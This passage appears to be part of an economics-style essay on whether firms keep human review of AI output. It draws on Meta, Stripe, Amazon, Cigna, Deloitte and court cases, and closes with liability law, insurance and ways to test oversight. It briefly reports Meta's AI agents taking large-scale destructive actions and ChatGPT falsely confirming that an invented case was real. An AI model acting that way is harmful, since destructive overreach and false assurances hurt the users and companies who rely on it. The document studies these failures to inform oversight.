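Tightly linked code is often older and more valuable, and more experienced people tend to look after it. A better test would change the linking while keeping the team and product the same. Companies sometimes split one large program into separate services so that a fault in one is less likely to bring down the others. If reviewers with the same workload and tools then check each change less closely, the tight links had probably led to closer review, while closer checking after the split would suggest the opposite.

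A company could also run an experiment in which it releases some randomly chosen changes behind a switch that lets staff turn them off immediately, which limits the damage a fault can do to everything else. Reviewers would need to know about the switch before deciding how closely to examine a change. The company could separately introduce automated review to teams in random order to measure how much human review it replaces.

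Many companies already have enough data for this. If reviews were independent, a researcher would need roughly 1,300 changes in each group to detect a five-percentage-point difference in coverage when coverage is around 70%. The company in He and colleagues' study produced about 7,000 pull requests a month. But reviews within a team aren't independent, so the number of teams would matter more than the number of changes.

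To find out whether the fall does harm, the company would also have to trace each serious fault to the change that caused it and record whether a person had reviewed that change. Comparing reviewed with unreviewed changes wouldn't be enough, because people tend to skip reviewing the ones that look safe. The company could instead have a person review some of the changes it was about to release without review, to see what faults it had been missing.

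## What companies, courts and insurers have done

The models predict that firms will cut human review where mistakes cost them little and keep it where they would pay for the damage. A few companies have published or leaked enough about their decisions to compare them with this prediction. These companies aren't a fair sample. An outage that loses millions of orders makes the news, but a shop that stops checking its product descriptions and suffers no harm has nothing to announce. Companies also choose what they disclose, often with customers or regulators in mind. The cases can therefore show that some firms behave as predicted, but not how many.

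### Meta's risk reviews

For years, Meta couldn't release a new feature on Facebook or Instagram until human assessors had considered whether it might violate privacy, harm children or spread false information. Allyn and Bond (2025), in *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, reported from internal documents that the company would soon automate up to 90% of these reviews. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually gets an "instant decision" that lists the risks and how to address them. The team itself then confirms that it has done so. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves new risks or the team asks.

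Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions, was automating only low-risk ones, and would audit the software's decisions. But the documents showed that it was also considering automation for sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people. The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025) reports that the company laid off more than 100 risk staff in October 2025. According to CPO Magazine, compliance chief Michel Protti told staff that the cuts mostly reflected the switch from manual to automatic review.

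Protti (2026), in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review*, presents AI as an assistant that fills in documents and flags legal requirements. PYMNTS's *Meta Deploys AI to Accelerate and Enhance Risk Review During Product Development* quotes him as writing that AI "doesn't replace human judgment". That may be true of the projects that people still review, but it's hard to see how it applies to projects that no person reviews.

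The questionnaire looks like the weak point. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told Allyn and Bond that most product managers and engineers aren't privacy experts and that some earlier self-assessments had become box-ticking exercises. Meta also judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. If a team leaves a risk out of its answers, the software may not flag it, and an auditor who reads only the answers won't find it either.

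When a feature harms teenagers, the teenagers bear most of the loss, which makes Meta resemble the firm that pays only a quarter of the damage from its errors. Regulation pushes Meta the other way, towards keeping reviews. Current and former employees say a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, an American regulator, obliges Meta to carry out privacy reviews. For users in the European Union, where the rules for online platforms are stricter, Meta's Irish headquarters kept control of decisions and oversight. The comparison is suggestive because the company and the technology are the same inside and outside the EU, but the published details don't include how many European reviews humans carry out.

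Meta has also replaced many of the people who moderate users' posts with AI. Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, relays employees' complaints to the Guardian that some teams had shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size and that the AI often misunderstood posts in languages other than English. Users whose posts Meta had wrongly removed found it harder to get them restored. Meta replied that in its latest tests the AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people and found 10% more violations.

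Both accounts could be right. Suppose human reviewers get 10% of decisions wrong in every language. If the AI gets 8% wrong in English, which makes up nine-tenths of the posts, and 15% wrong in other languages, total mistakes fall by 13% even though mistakes in other languages rise by half. A lower average error rate can therefore justify cutting reviewers overall without justifying it for every group.

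### When Meta's own systems fail

Errors in Meta's internal code harm the company directly. A Reuters investigation, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), describes Meta's plan to have AI agents do much of the daily work under smaller human teams. Meta laid off 10% of its staff in May 2026 but dropped its plans for a second round in November. By then employees were in revolt, some investors doubted the AI spending, and internal data suggested that the agents weren't raising productivity as much as executives had hoped.

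InternetUA's *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (2026) gives Reuters' main figures. Over a year, changes to Meta's internal code rose 220%, but new or updated features that reached users rose only 36%. Major technical incidents and possible data leaks rose 40%, and staff time spent fixing them rose 70%. Agents had also taken large-scale destructive actions that a person would probably not have taken.

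Incidents per code change fell by about 56%, but incidents per feature rose by about 3%, and each incident took about 21% more staff time to fix. The per-feature figure seems more useful because users benefit from features, not code changes. It doesn't show that thinner review caused the incidents, because the data don't include how much of the code people had reviewed. Meta retreated from the layoffs, but that doesn't mean it restored checks.

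### Two companies that check more

The payments company Stripe uses coding agents that turn requests into finished changes unattended. Its *Minions* reports that Stripe merges more than 1,300 pull requests a week that agents wrote entirely, up from 1,000, and that people review them all. In an earlier post, Stripe called developer attention one of its most constrained resources. Stripe used the agents to save developers time on writing code and kept human review, though that scarcity might push a firm to drop it.

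If an average review takes 20 minutes, 1,300 reviews a week take about 433 hours, roughly the working time of 11 people. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stripe's code supports more than $1 trillion in payments a year and has complex dependencies on banks and regulators. A payment error would hurt merchants first, but Stripe could also lose customers and get into trouble with regulators. The company doesn't say how long its reviews take or how many changes reviewers reject, and an approval without comment would also count as human review.

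Amazon tightened its checks after its shopping website failed several times in March 2026. According to NDTV, which summarises Business Insider's reporting on internal documents, Amazon lost about 120,000 orders in an incident on 2 March and 6.3 million in another on 5 March. It then announced a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that can directly affect customers. Engineers who change these systems must document the change and get two people to review it, which Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president responsible, called "controlled friction".

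Amazon disputes how much AI contributed to the incidents. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats a Financial Times report that less senior engineers now needed a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that this was untrue. It says none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. But *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a Financial Times finding that an internal document had listed AI-assisted changes as a factor until someone deleted the reference before a meeting.

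The denial may be compatible with the two-reviewer rule if that rule covers everyone who changes a critical system, whether or not they use AI. This makes Amazon's case good evidence that a firm will add review after expensive failures, but weak evidence about how firms treat AI output specifically. The larger outage also followed a change that someone had released without going through the formal approval process, so more careful reviewers wouldn't have prevented it.

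Amazon is the clearest case here of a company protecting its weak links. The internal briefing described the incidents as having a "high blast radius", meaning that one fault affected many other things. As Kremer's model predicts, the company concentrated its extra checks on the systems where a fault would do the most damage. Amazon itself bore much of the cost through lost sales, although independent sellers on the site presumably lost money too.

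But firms can also limit how much damage one mistake does to the whole system. In its public statement, Amazon blames its systems for letting one team's mistake have a broader impact than it should have. If engineers fix that, the next mistake will do less damage, so each human check will be worth less.

### AI companies that have stopped reading the code

Anthropic's prediction that human review will become the bottleneck does not show how the company will respond. Bodkin and colleagues quote Boris Cherny, the creator of its coding tool, Claude Code, who places Anthropic at the third of his steps of AI adoption and says that it is "pushing toward 4". At step three, automatic reviews and limits on what goes into the agents replace most human checks, and people step in only for exceptions. At step four, the AI starts most of the agents.

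Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, says he barely looks at raw code any more. A colleague who writes as "roon" thinks people were still reading the code one or one and a half model generations ago.

These statements describe individual habits and general ambitions, so the companies may still review their most sensitive code closely. The companies also sell coding agents, so they have a reason to advertise how little supervision the agents need. But staff would be unlikely to invent an admission that they no longer understand their own work. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I don't understand why".

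Skipping review can be sensible for research code that will run only once. It's riskier when the code affects how a model is trained. Bodkin and colleagues point out that a flaw can then end up in the model itself, where it may be undetectable and fixing it requires retraining. The lab pays for the retraining, but a flaw that nobody finds may harm the model's users and the public.

### A review that took 1.2 seconds

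A health insurance case that predates the current AI boom shows how little a required review can involve. In 2023 ProPublica reported that the American insurer Cigna used software to compare each patient's diagnosis with the tests and treatments the company would pay for. Many states expected a doctor to examine a claim before an insurer rejected it on medical grounds, but Cigna's software passed the mismatches to company doctors, who signed the rejections in batches without opening the patients' files.

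Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours.

Cigna replied that the system covered common, low-cost procedures and sped up payments to doctors. It also said that nobody was denied care, because the review came after treatment, but a patient could still be left with the bill. For one medical test, Cigna had estimated that only about 5% of patients would appeal, so most people with a wrongly rejected claim would have paid the bill themselves. Such an insurer saves money by skipping human review and may save more when the software is wrong.

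### When someone outside does the checking

Deloitte Australia wrote a report on the welfare system for the government in 2025, under a contract worth about A$440,000. Chris Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited research that didn't exist. It also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used an AI model, and agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee.

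The checks Deloitte made before delivering the report aren't public. Looking up a reference takes a few minutes, so a thorough check would have cost very little compared with the fee. The government department said that the recommendations still stood, so the false references didn't ruin the whole product as a failed O-ring would, but they made the rest harder to trust. Rudge did the checking unpaid, and Deloitte kept most of its fee.

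Courts have been stricter with lawyers. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on two lawyers and their firm for a filing that relied on cases ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and the reply was yes. This is an extreme example of automated review by a system prone to the same errors as the one that produced the work.

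In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), a lawyer at one firm used AI tools to prepare an outline that contained false citations and sent it to a second firm, which put them into a brief. Nobody at either firm checked them. The court-appointed official handling the dispute ordered the firms to pay about $31,100 and rejected the request they had made in the brief, which also hurt their client. As in the models of interdependent teams, each firm could have caught the error, and each seems to have relied on the other.

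A California appeal court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025) after finding that 21 of the 23 case quotations in an opening brief were invented. It also refused to award costs to the other side, whose lawyers hadn't noticed the fabrications. That gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' quotations.

The fines are probably too small to explain careful behaviour by themselves. If a brief has 25 citations, each takes 5 minutes to check, and the lawyer's time is worth $400 an hour, checking them all costs about $830. A $10,000 fine justifies that expense only if a lawyer who skips the check has more than about an 8% chance of being fined. Lost clients and professional discipline may matter more. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (2025), an Alabama judge removed three lawyers from the case after deciding that fines weren't working as a deterrent.

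### Making firms pay for more of the damage

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes firms responsible for more of the harm their software causes. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can presume a defect if the company withholds evidence it should disclose.

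If an error passes through several companies and more than one is liable, the directive also lets the victim claim the full amount from any liable company. The liable companies then have to divide the cost among themselves. A company that builds on a supplier's unchecked AI code therefore can't tell an injured customer to pursue the supplier instead.

But the law covers only individuals and certain kinds of harm, such as injury, property damage and the loss of personal data. A patient who received the wrong dose because of faulty software could claim under it, but a client who paid for a bad consultancy report or a shop that lost orders could not.

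Liability of this kind doesn't require human review. A company that prevents injuries with better tests is in the same position as one that prevents just as many with careful reviewers. This seems sensible, because it lets firms use whichever method works best. Liability works less well when the victim never learns that software caused the harm, or when the company can't afford to pay.

The EU's AI Act requires that the people supervising a high-risk AI system be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The organisation using the system must give this job to people with enough training and authority. The EU has postponed these rules to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, firms in these fields have less legal reason to keep a reviewer they would otherwise drop.

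Insurance can give firms more or less reason to review AI outputs. Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. A firm whose policy has such an exclusion must itself pay for harm from generative AI that the policy would otherwise cover, so it has more reason to check. Insurance that covers AI failures can have the opposite effect. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched cover through the Lloyd's of London market for losses from AI tools that perform worse than expected.

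That kind of insurance takes the loss off the firm again, which could encourage it to check less. The insurer then has a reason to require checks or charge more to clients who skip them. But it needs to know how often the AI is wrong, and a firm that has stopped reviewing the AI's outputs may not know. Insurers may therefore have to pay for some of the audits themselves.

### Does a duty to have a reviewer ensure review?

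Making a person responsible for an output does not ensure that they check it. Cigna had doctors sign its rejections, and the lawyers in the citation cases were already responsible for what they filed. California has since required that a doctor or other qualified professional, not AI, make any decision to refuse care on medical grounds. That rules out fully automatic refusals, but a professional who signs fifty at a time may still satisfy a rule that specifies only who must decide.

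The AI Act requires supervisors to be able to understand the system, not just sign off. But Bodkin and colleagues note that it doesn't specify clearly how much they must understand. A company might meet the requirement with a training course and a stop button, even if nobody ever uses the button.

A reviewer also needs the power to stop the work. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, where a change can still run after a person rejects it, from an effective gate, where the rejection blocks the change. A regulator could test for an effective gate by submitting a harmless change, having the reviewer reject it and seeing whether it runs anyway. Amazon's larger outage suggests also testing whether an engineer can release a change without sending it for approval.

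Neither test shows whether reviewers pay attention. Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI help. If they can't, work on it stops until they can. Because the auditors examine only a sample, this should take much less work than reviewing everything again. Bodkin and colleagues also expect staff to check more carefully if they know they may have to explain their work, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions did more checking.

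Staff could get around such an audit by approving work unread and studying it only after the auditors chose it, though short notice would make that harder. An employer would still need planted errors, because a person can understand a piece of code and miss the fault in it.
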